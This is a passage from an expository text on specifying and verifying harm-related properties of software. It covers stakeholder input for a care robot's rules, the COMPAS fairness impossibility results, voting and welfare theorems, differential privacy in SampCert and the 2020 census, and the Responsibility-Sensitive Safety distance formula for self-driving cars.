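The rule language also limits what rule writers can express, because they must declare every event and measurable fact before using it in a rule. ALMI's emergency rules refer to falls, alarms, calls and whether the user assents or responds. A rule cannot depend on whether a visitor is in the room until someone declares that fact and gives the robot a way to detect it. Detecting visitors would also raise a privacy question.

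People who will never operate the robot are the most likely to be missing from the discussion. Calinescu and colleagues mention that a camera can invade the privacy of bystanders as well as the user's. Neighbours also have an interest in ALMI's rules. If the user refuses help after a fall and the kitchen then catches fire, the revised R3 can delay the call by up to a minute. The refusal is a good reason not to send the user an ambulance, but it has no bearing on the safety of the family upstairs. A neighbour at the meeting might have asked for the smoke alarm to override the ban.

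Some non-users are even harder to identify. When the robot calls an ambulance that the user doesn't need, someone else in the city may wait longer for one. Nobody can know in advance who that patient will be, but the ambulance service could speak for them. The participants would also need to know how often ALMI raises false alarms, which they cannot learn from the rules.

Future users can differ from the people the designers consulted. A user who is deaf or speaks another language may not answer "Are you okay?", and the robot would then treat them as unresponsive and call for help against their wishes. Calinescu and colleagues recognise that designers may not know a user's preferences until the robot is in use. They suggest that robots should adapt to those preferences, but say that how to do this without losing the formal guarantees is an unsolved problem.

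Townsend and colleagues argue that wider participation can reduce harm to vulnerable and marginalised people and makes the resulting rules more legitimate. Their paper is a proof of concept and does not test either claim. The eight participants listed in the 2024 evaluation include no patient, carer or other end user. The later experiments, whose participants were professionals, compared tools and ways of working. None compared rules written by experts with rules that the people affected had helped to write, so the experiments cannot show which harms the experts missed.

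The closest evidence compares methods of writing rules rather than the people who write them. Feng and colleagues, whose paper used an AI model to relate terms, asked a philosopher and a psychologist to write rules without guidance for a phone app that monitors lung disease, and they wrote 19. A lawyer and a doctor, who worked through the principles and capabilities systematically, wrote 57 for a robot that helps people with dementia. Their rules covered more of the system but contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. The two pairs then swapped systems and used the full method, including the automatic checks. They wrote 26 and 28 rules, with none of the problems the tool checks for left at the end, but the work took at least twice as long as systematic writing alone.

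The two groups had different professions and began with different systems, and all four participants were again co-authors. Even so, the experiment suggests that a systematic procedure helps people notice more and that longer sets of rules need automatic checks. Both findings may also hold for a larger, more varied group, but the experiment did not test that.

Adding people to the discussion does not make the list of harms complete. Townsend and colleagues hold that working out what a principle requires can never be finished, because new circumstances can always call for another exception. They would stop when further refinement no longer adds confidence. That is a sensible practical rule, but people may be confident only because nobody present has thought of another concern. Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria as a goal for future research. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic,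 and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates the rules into logic that standard solvers can handle, concludes that the whole system still needs an ethical review.

Adding participants will also lead to more disagreements. Townsend and colleagues rely on the participants' judgement of which principle matters most in each situation, and accept that some disagreements will remain. If the user ranks privacy first and a carer ranks safety first, a solver can prove that their rules conflict and show exactly when, but it cannot determine whose rule should take priority. Impossibility results also limit what any procedure for combining their rankings can achieve.

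## When the parties' demands cannot all be met

An exception for smoke alarms would resolve the conflict between ALMI's two emergency rules, but rewording the rules cannot resolve every conflict. Sometimes each party's demand is reasonable and precisely stated, but no program can satisfy a specification that includes both. A faster solver would not help either. Some of the best-known examples come from attempts to define fairness.

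### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will reoffend. American courts use such scores in decisions about bail and parole, and in some states about sentences. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up which of them had new arrests within two years. It treated any score above 4 as a warning, or flag. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

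| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share who had been flagged, called the false-positive rate (FPR), was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, the share who had not been flagged, called the false-negative rate (FNR), was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

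Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that these error rates ignore the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Northpointe preferred to compare the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who reoffend, which was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Statisticians call equality on this measure predictive parity. A related requirement, calibration, is that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS roughly met this requirement too.

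Both sides were counting the same mistakes. The 805 black defendants who were mistakenly flagged made up 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% for white defendants. They also made up 37% of the black defendants who were flagged, compared with 41% for white defendants. The first comparison matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and fears a mistaken flag, and the second to a judge deciding how far to trust a flag. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

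### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

1. The number who reoffend is pN.
2. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so the number of correct flags is pN(1 − FNR).
3. A share PPV of all flags is correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken flags for every correct one.
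4. The false-positive rate is the number of mistaken flags divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend.

Putting these together and cancelling N gives

*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 50% and 30%:

| | Group with base rate 50% | Group with base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
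| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| Mistaken flags | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

The tool's designers can't remove this gap without changing the PPV or the FNR in at least one group. But different base rates explain only part of the gap in the COMPAS data. If black defendants had the same PPV and FNR as white defendants, their false-positive rate under the equation would be 38%, which is well above the 23% for white defendants but below the actual 45%.

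Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration:** among people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% reoffend.
- **Balance for people who do not reoffend:** their average score is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for people who reoffend:** their average score is also the same in both groups.

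A short calculation shows the conflict. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

*py + (1 − p)x = p*, which rearranges to *x = p(1 − y + x)*

If the groups have different base rates, the same x and y must satisfy this equation for two values of p. That is possible only if the bracket is zero, so x is 0 and y is 1. Everyone who will reoffend then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

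The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. With equal base rates, giving everyone the same score would satisfy all three, although that score would be useless to a judge. A tool that simply flags people, rather than scoring them, can also satisfy the conditions if it never flags anyone by mistake. Its PPV is then 100% and its FPR is zero in both groups, so its error rates can be equal even if it misses some people who reoffend.

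Asking for only approximate equality helps to a limited extent. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the situation must come closer to perfect prediction or to equal base rates. Looser limits are easier to meet, but someone has to decide which differences to tolerate. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept the PPV at 59% for both groups, lowering the false-positive rate for black defendants to that of white defendants would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend. Courts could instead use different cut-off scores for the two groups and let the PPV differ, but a black and a white defendant with the same score could then get different labels because of their race.

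The consequences of an error also depend on what courts do with a flag. Suppose a flag adds 12 months to a sentence. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants. If a flag instead brings a place in a drug treatment programme, a missed flag may be the more harmful mistake. The score is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the score alone which error rate should be equal for both groups.

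The COMPAS data also measure reoffending by rearrest, and Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, a comparison can mislead even when the arrest records are perfect. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had put its data together. Correcting it lowered the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates. Better data could change the size of the conflict in Broward County, but would remove it only if the corrected base rates were equal.

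### Proving that a program is fair

When definitions of fairness conflict, a verifier cannot prove that a program meets all of them, but it can prove that the program meets one chosen definition for a particular population. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) treats this as an ordinary verification problem, with a population model as the precondition and the fairness definition as the postcondition. The population model describes how characteristics such as age and education vary among the people the program will evaluate.

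In their example, a program hires job applicants who went to one of the five best colleges or whose years of experience minus their college's rank is more than −5. The program never reads an applicant's ethnicity. In the population model, applicants have an average of 10 years' experience, but the average college rank is 25 for the majority and 30 for a minority. Under this model, the program hires about 19% of the majority and 9% of the minority. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) gives 80% as a common minimum for the ratio between two such rates, and here the ratio is just under 50%. If both groups had attended equally ranked colleges, the same program would have hired them at the same rate and met that minimum.

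Albarghouthi and colleagues built FairSquare, a tool that checks such claims automatically. It divides the space of possible applicants into boxes on which the program's decision is known, and adds up the boxes' probabilities. These sums give a lower and an upper limit for each hiring rate. The tool keeps adding boxes until the limits are close enough to prove or disprove the claim.

The verifier from Boetius and colleagues uses a similar idea for neural networks but finds the limits faster. On problems that both tools could solve, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. The team also tested it on small networks that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It could check whether a ten-unit network treated the sexes equally when the network used up to seven facts about each person. Eight facts gave 2.4 billion possible combinations,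 and the verifier did not finish in the hour allowed. These networks are far smaller than the image classifiers in the neural network competition, partly because a verifier has to calculate how common each kind of person is as well as what the network decides.

Later tools either depend less on an exact model of the population or check different definitions of fairness. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) limits a classifier's unfairness over every population close to the observed sample. These populations include, with high probability, the one the sample came from. The method still assumes that the recorded outcomes and group memberships are accurate, so it would not correct for the difference between reoffending and rearrest.

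In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) chose individual fairness, which requires the same decision for people who differ only in a sensitive characteristic such as sex. Their method, ProF, changes a network's parameters and proves that the repaired network treats everyone in the neighbourhood of certain sample cases alike. In tests across whole datasets, it also removed about 96% of the measured unfairness, but this improvement is not proven outside those neighbourhoods. The hiring program above would satisfy the basic form of individual fairness because it never reads ethnicity. ProF can also require equal treatment when other characteristics differ slightly, which is harder to satisfy, but someone must decide how much difference counts as slight.

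Another option is to monitor decisions as a system makes them. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, describe a tool that raises an alarm when a chosen measure crosses a limit. They used it to examine content moderation in the Google Play Store in December 2025. Software handled over 90% of moderation decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month, but the figure for German often fell below 80% and rose to nearly 100% at weekends. The monitor counts real cases, so it needs no population model, but its results cover only decisions already made. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) describes a method that intervenes in the decisions, with guarantees that hold with high probability in the short term and in the limit over a long run.

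A person has to supply the definition for each of these tools. *FairLint-DL* (2026), a tool for programmers, reports several fairness measures side by side because the impossibility results rule out satisfying all of them. People can then see a program's trade-offs, but they still have to choose which to accept.

### Combining rankings

Fairness definitions compare groups. Software that serves several people also has to combine what the individuals want. Suppose a clinic's scheduling program has to choose between three orders for seeing patients:

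| | Seen first | Seen second | Seen third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order X | Ann | Carol | Bob |
| Order Y | Bob | Ann | Carol |
| Order Z | Carol | Bob | Ann |

Each patient wants to be seen as early as possible, so Ann and Carol prefer X to Y, Ann and Bob prefer Y to Z, and Bob and Carol prefer Z to X. The clinic can't use majority votes to rank the three orders, because two patients will prefer another order to whichever one it ranks first.

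In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. It concerns rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and return a single consistent ranking for the group. Arrow's theorem, in its usual modern form, is that no such rule for two or more people can meet all four of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
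2. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group's ranking puts X above Y.
3. The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where they place other options.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

Familiar voting rules fail at least one condition. Suppose five voters each give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Three of them rank X, Y, Z and two rank Y, Z, X, so Y beats X by 7 points to 6. If those two move Z to the bottom, X beats Y by 8 points to 7. This breaks the third condition, because nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

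Giving up the first condition is sometimes reasonable. When the options lie along a line, such as the number of minutes ALMI should wait before calling for help, people often have a favourite and like other options less the further they are from it. Suppose the user's favourite is 4 minutes, the carer's is 1 and a neighbour's is 0. One minute then wins a majority vote against any longer wait, because the carer and the neighbour prefer it, and against any shorter wait, because the carer and the user prefer it. Preferences of this kind never produce a cycle in majority votes.

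Arrow's theorem excludes only rules that use rankings and nothing else. It holds even if everyone reports their true ranking, so Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, is mistaken to attribute it partly to the need to give voters a reason to be honest. Other theorems deal with honesty. Eckersley is right that Arrow's theorem depends on having no way to compare one person's preferences with another's. If the clinic can measure how much each patient gains or loses on a common scale, it can add up the gains and losses, and the theorem no longer applies.

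### Adding up welfare

A common scale makes more rules possible, but people still have to choose between them. Suppose the clinic can replace its present timetable with A, B or C, and the numbers measure how well each patient would do:

| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Total | Worst-off patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present timetable | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| A | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
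| C | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

A rule that maximises the total selects A, while one that does the best it can for the worst-off patient selects B. The Pareto criterion approves a change if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and only C meets it when compared with the present timetable. Each rule is easy to write in a formal language, and a verifier could prove that a scheduling program follows it. But no timetable would satisfy a specification that required all three.

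The Pareto criterion needs no common scale because it does not compare Ann's gain with Carol's loss. But it needs a baseline, and it protects whatever people already have. If the clinic has neglected Carol for years, a rule that forbids any loss to Ann or Bob preserves the neglect. Without a baseline, the criterion rules out an option only if another would make someone better off and no one worse off. A, B and C all pass this weaker test, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

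Adding up welfare requires more knowledge. If the clinic had recorded Carol's welfare in units a tenth of the size, her numbers would be ten times as large and B would have the highest total. Carol's ranking of the timetables would not change, so we cannot tell from her choices alone which scale is right.

Public bodies use common scales anyway, and Eckersley mentions two. Britain's National Health Service counts quality-adjusted years of life, and the US Environmental Protection Agency values a reduction in risk by what people would pay for it. These scales make decisions possible, but each includes a contestable judgement, such as how much worse a year in a wheelchair is than a year without one, or whether willingness to pay, which depends on income, is a good measure of what a life is worth.

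### Populations that do not exist yet

Some decisions also affect who will exist. Eckersley's examples include software that helps to allocate medical resources, which can affect people's fertility as well as their health. Philosophers who study such choices have proved that several plausible principles contradict each other even when everyone's welfare is known and comparable. One of these theorems, by Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions. Welfare above zero means a life worth living:

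- **Quality:** some population in which everyone has very high welfare is at least as good as any population in which everyone has very low positive welfare.
- **Addition:** raising everyone's welfare and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** if a small group is well off and a large enough group is badly off, it is at least as good for the same number of people to share an equal level slightly above the lower one.
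- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and everyone is equally well off in the first, it is better than the second whenever its welfare level is higher than anyone's in the second.

To see the contradiction, start with the happy population that the quality condition promises, and suppose everyone in it has a welfare of 100:

1. Raise everyone to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1. By the addition condition, this is no worse.
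2. Give the same number of people a welfare of 2 each. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good as step 1.
3. Give them all 3 instead. By dominance, this is better than step 2.

The population produced in step 3 is therefore better than the happy population. But everyone in the step 3 population has very low welfare, so the quality condition requires the happy population to be at least as good. No ranking of all four populations can meet every condition.

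Some philosophers reject one of the conditions. Michael Huemer, for example, argues that a sufficiently large population with lives barely worth living is better than a very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into software while people disagree so widely about it. Training software on human judgements doesn't avoid the choice, because any complete ranking it learns must violate at least one condition.

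Eckersley proposes making the software's objective uncertain instead. In one version, the software can treat two outcomes as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in a cycle like the one above must then be uncertain. If only one were uncertain, the software could deduce it from the others.

Another version gives each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them is 25% or more. In general, if the cycle has n steps, at least one of these probabilities is 1/n or more.

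A verifier could check that software never chooses an option when a definitely better one is available, but this partial specification doesn't cover the cases that people argue about most. Eckersley lists several possible responses to those cases, including asking a person, choosing at random and doing nothing, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing is still a decision that has consequences for patients, and a person who is asked to decide faces the same contradiction. Uncertainty has a practical benefit, because it gives software a reason to ask for supervision before it sacrifices one principle to another.

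### Reaching a compromise

People make decisions together despite these theorems. One approach, from bargaining theory, is to look for an agreement that everyone prefers to no agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximises the product of people's gains over what they would get without an agreement.

In the clinic, none of the three new timetables makes everyone better off, but a mixture can. If the clinic uses A half the time and B the other half, average welfare is 7 for Ann, 6 for Bob and 2.5 for Carol, and all three gain. The product of the gains is highest when the clinic uses A about 52% of the time. Recording Carol's welfare in smaller units would multiply every product by the same number, so the best mixture would not change. Nash's method therefore avoids comparing one person's units with another's.

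The method still depends on what happens if people fail to agree. If Ann could get 7 without a deal, perhaps by going to a private clinic, the best mixture would use A about 59% of the time. Ann gains and Carol loses only because Ann has a better alternative. Bargaining theorists regard this as a realistic feature of negotiation. It is less attractive as a standard for public software, because it carries existing advantages into the agreement.

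Deliberation can change the problem before anyone calculates a solution. People who discuss a rule may discover that they disagree about a fact, or think of an option that nobody had listed. Ammann includes both deliberation and bargaining in ARIA's research plans. Discussion cannot make the three conditions on risk scores compatible when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but people can discuss which condition matters most for a particular use.

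A guaranteed minimum for each person limits how much anyone can lose in a compromise. If no patient may fall below 2, the clinic can't use A, and C has the highest total of the remaining timetables. With a minimum of 3, only B is possible. The minimum is easy to check because a verifier can examine one person at a time. But with a minimum of 5, all four timetables fail, and the specification is again impossible to meet. If patients set their own minimums, any one of them can block every change by asking for too much.

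Someone then has to choose the threshold, the fairness definition or the bargaining method. People often leave such choices to a body with recognised authority, such as a legislature, a regulator or a hospital board. Albarghouthi and colleagues imagine a government agency publishing a population model based on the census, which organisations would have to use to measure the fairness of their software. A legislature could similarly choose the definition of fairness. Its authority would come from a procedure that people accept and from their ability to challenge and replace its decisions.

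Suppose a legislature requires risk scores to have equal false-positive rates, and a verifier proves that a new score complies for the official population model. Northpointe could accept every step of the proof and still argue that the law should have required predictive parity, because the proof would not show that the legislature chose the right compromise.

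## Narrower guarantees that stand in for harm

Engineers rarely wait for disputes like the one over COMPAS to end. They usually choose a narrower property that a verifier can handle and that should keep harm low, and prove that instead. Two well-developed examples are differential privacy, which limits what a person risks by being in a database, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which requires that a car never cause a crash, though it may still be involved in one.

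### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who carry the sickle cell trait, and later the number of patients other than Ann who carry it. Both figures describe thousands of people, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether Ann carries the trait. Dwork and Roth (2014) call this a differencing attack in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. The hospital could refuse to answer suspicious pairs of questions, but a refusal can itself reveal something, and if the questions can be complicated enough, there may be no procedure that recognises every dangerous pair.

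Differential privacy deals with the problem by adding random noise to the results. A program is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

*Pr(result is in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result is in S, without the record)*

and the same holds with the two databases swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that someone chooses. If ε is 0, the results cannot depend on the data at all. If ε is 0.1, including Ann's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. The definition compares runs on two databases, so it is a hyperproperty.

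A program can make a count meet the definition by adding a random whole number to it, positive or negative, with each further step from zero less likely by a factor of e^ε. Ann's record changes the true count by at most one, so it changes the probability of publishing any particular figure by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε at 0.1, the published count is wrong by about 10 on average, which hardly matters for a city of 300,000 people but makes the figure nearly useless for a street of 30.

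Privacy losses add up. Two counts each published at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 0.2, so statisticians treat ε as a budget to divide among everything they publish. Dwork and Roth show that no method can avoid this accumulation, because overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy.

### A limit on any kind of cost

The definition mentions only probabilities, but a limit on harm follows from it. Let p(z) be the probability that the program publishes result z if Ann's record is in the database, and q(z) the probability if it is not. Let C(z) be the average cost to Ann of everything that happens after the hospital publishes z, in whatever units she likes, as long as it is never negative. Then:

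1. By the definition, p(z) ≤ e^ε × q(z) for every result z.
2. Multiplying both sides by C(z) gives C(z)p(z) ≤ e^ε × C(z)q(z). This step needs C(z) not to be negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.
3. Adding up over all results gives

*expected cost if Ann takes part ≤ e^ε × expected cost if she does not*

If Ann stays out of the database and has a 2% chance of losing £1,000, her expected cost is £20. Taking part at ε = 0.1 can raise it to £22.10 at most, an increase of about 10.5%. This limit is less comforting for someone who already faces a large expected cost, because an expected cost of £5,000 could rise by more than £500.

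The argument holds whatever Ann fears. Bob may fear for his job, and Carol may fear that a violent former husband will find her, and the same inequality holds for both at once. Dwork and Roth prove it for any such measure of how well things turn out for a person. The guarantee avoids most of the difficulties of defining harm directly in a specification, because nobody has to list the harms, agree on a common scale or vote on whose fears matter most. It also covers harms nobody has thought of yet, provided they come about through the published results.

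Dwork and Roth assume that whoever holds the data is trustworthy, so the limit does not apply if a thief copies the hospital's original records. The limit also weakens for groups. If all five members of a family take part at ε = 0.1, the limit for the family's data as a whole uses 5ε, so the factor rises from 1.105 to about 1.65.

Many systems use a weaker definition that adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality. If δ is too large, the guarantee can become useless. In a database of n people, a δ of about 1/n would permit a program that publishes the complete record of one person chosen at random, which is certain to expose someone even though each person's risk is small.

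### SampCert

Differentially private software has often failed because of its noise. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds fractions, so some published values may be possible only if Ann's record is in the database, and an attacker who sees one knows that she is there. SampCert, the verified program that Amazon uses to add noise, avoids this by calculating with exact whole numbers and ratios. In *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 12,000 lines of Lean to prove that its noise has exactly the right probabilities and that such noise gives the promised privacy. For one common kind of noise, SampCert ran more than twice as fast as an unverified program by the researchers who devised the method.

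According to Lean, SampCert runs in AWS Clean Rooms, a service that lets companies analyse data together. When de Medeiros and colleagues described it, Amazon had deployed only the programs that generate noise, not the verified programs that answer questions about a database and work out how much noise each answer needs. The proof also assumes that the operating system supplies random bytes, and it does not rule out an attacker learning something by timing the program. SampCert accepts any ε its user enters, and the proof is equally valid for 0.1 and 20.

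### The smoker

Dwork and Roth give an example of a harm that differential privacy does not prevent. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premiums go up. The insurer already knows that he smokes, so it needs only the study's conclusion, which would have been the same without his record. Dwork (2011) used an earlier version of the example to present the problem of separating harm from usefulness.

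Differential privacy limits only the cost that Mary's taking part adds, which here is a small share of the total. Suppose the study has a 95% chance of finding the link if she stays out, and the finding would cost her £1,000 in premiums, so her expected cost is £950. If she takes part at ε = 0.1, the chance that the study misses the link can fall from 5% to about 4.5% at the lowest, which raises her expected cost by at most £5.

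How much Mary loses depends on the baseline. She loses £950 compared with no study, but almost nothing compared with the same study without her record. She may also gain from the study, since Dwork's Mary joins a programme to stop smoking after learning of the risk. A rule against every such loss would forbid any study from which an insurer could learn something true about smokers. Dwork and Roth therefore accept that differential privacy does not promise "unconditional freedom from harm".

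Mary's decision alone makes no difference, but if a thousand smokers refused to take part, the study might never find the link. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee limits their combined influence only to a factor of e^100, which is too large to matter in practice. This is deliberate, because a study whose results stayed the same when its whole population changed would be worthless. The guarantee therefore protects each smoker from the consequences of her own participation, but it does not protect smokers as a group from what other people learn about them.

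### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau must by law keep people's answers confidential. It must also publish figures detailed enough for states to draw voting districts. For the 2020 census it adopted differential privacy because faster computers, voter lists and commercial databases had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous tables. The Bureau then had to choose ε, and it raised the figure repeatedly. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives the budgets for its trial releases, and the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) gives the final one:

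| | ε for people | ε for housing | Total | Factor e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four trial releases | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Trial release of April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | about 199,000 |
| Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | about 328 million |

Because no probability can be more than 1, a factor of 328 million means the inequality limits only events that would have had a chance of less than about one in 328 million without Ann's answers. For anything she would ordinarily fear, the proof gives no meaningful limit on her expected harm. The Bureau also used a relaxed definition with a small δ, and it published some figures, including each state's total population, with no noise.

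People in the census data may still have been well protected. The factor describes the worst case, in which an attacker extracts everything possible from all the published tables together, and real attackers may extract far less. The National Academies conclude only that the protection achieved at such high values is "harder to know". If people were safe, it was for reasons that the theorem does not establish.

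The budget rose because people who used the data objected to errors. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* reports that analysts found significant distortions in the early releases, particularly for small areas and in figures on race and ethnicity. In response, the Bureau set a target that in any area of at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within 5 percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method, but the case was later dropped. Some users asked for nearly perfect figures for every census block, the smallest area the Bureau reports on. The Census Bureau (2021) refused because that would have left it unable to protect anyone.

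The demographer Steven Ruggles, who had earlier criticised the method as inaccurate, also raised the opposite objection. News Center Maine quotes him as saying that the final ε was so high that it would give little privacy. The Campaign Legal Center's *Understanding Differential Privacy and Its Impact on 2020 Census Data* (2021) looked at the risks and benefits for communities of colour, which have an interest in both accurate districts and confidentiality. With differential privacy, people did not have to argue about which harms count, but they still had to argue about ε, because the noise that protects individuals also makes the figures less accurate for those who rely on them.

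### The ban on noise

The Department of Commerce oversees the Census Bureau, and its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (June 2026) forbids the Bureau to add noise to any new statistics. The Bureau must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding them or combining areas, and may withhold them as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the order does not change the published 2020 data but will affect the 2030 census, and that statistics for small areas and small groups are likely to lose detail.

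Dwork and Roth show that a privacy guarantee that holds whatever else an attacker knows requires randomness, unless the program ignores its data. Suppose the Bureau rounds counts to the nearest ten, so 14 becomes 10 and 15 becomes 20. A neighbour who knows of 14 people with some characteristic, and is unsure only about Ann, learns from a published 20 that she has it too. Every fixed rule that gives different results for different data has such a boundary somewhere. Rounding can still make most people harder to identify, but nobody can prove that it protects Ann from every possible neighbour.

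In the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), five organisations of researchers and data users responded that the result would be less privacy, less usable data, or both. In Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, who led the Bureau's move to differential privacy as its chief scientist, expects that most people who draw voting districts would find the coarser data unusable. Counties with a couple of hundred residents might disappear from some tables.

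The order also pleased people who had campaigned against the Bureau's methods. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026) describes a suit by the conservative group America First Legal to have the 2020 figures revised. According to Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*, such groups believe the privacy techniques help Democrats, a belief several statisticians attribute to misinformation. The state totals that determine seats in Congress contained no noise.

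The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) calls the balance between accuracy, confidentiality and detail a policy choice and reports that the Department of Commerce put accuracy first.

### The safe following distance

A self-driving car can hurt people even if its software makes no mistakes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on every side. If one of them swerves into it, the first car cannot get out of the way, and the only way to rule out such a crash is not to drive at all.

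A company also can't easily show by testing that crashes are rare enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked for the driving-technology company Mobileye, put a human driver's risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of driving. They think the public will demand that machines be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and it would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

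Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it can't see well. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must. The rule about hitting from behind gives a minimum distance to the car ahead:

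*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B*

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The terms are:

- **v** and **w**, the speeds of the car behind and the car in front.
- **ρ**, the response time, from the moment the gap becomes too short until the car behind starts to brake.
- **a**, the most that the car behind may accelerate during the response time.
- **b**, the least that it must brake afterwards.
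- **B**, the most that the car in front is assumed to brake.

The formula describes an emergency stop. The car in front brakes as hard as B allows and stops after w²/2B metres. The car behind covers vρ + ½aρ² metres before it reacts. By then it may be travelling at v + aρ, and it needs another (v + aρ)²/2b metres to stop. The gap must be at least the difference between the total distances the two cars travel.

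Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, or 72 km/h. The car behind responds in one second, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s². The car in front may brake at 8 m/s². Then

*d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres*

If the car behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls from 60.5 to about 40.3 metres, and the minimum gap falls to about 36.3 metres.

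The proof that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front works by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car must respond as the formula assumes, and the minimum is by definition long enough for it to stop in time. The car keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and then the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a proof tool for systems that combine software with physical motion, to prove that no such collision occurs.

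### Who chooses the numbers

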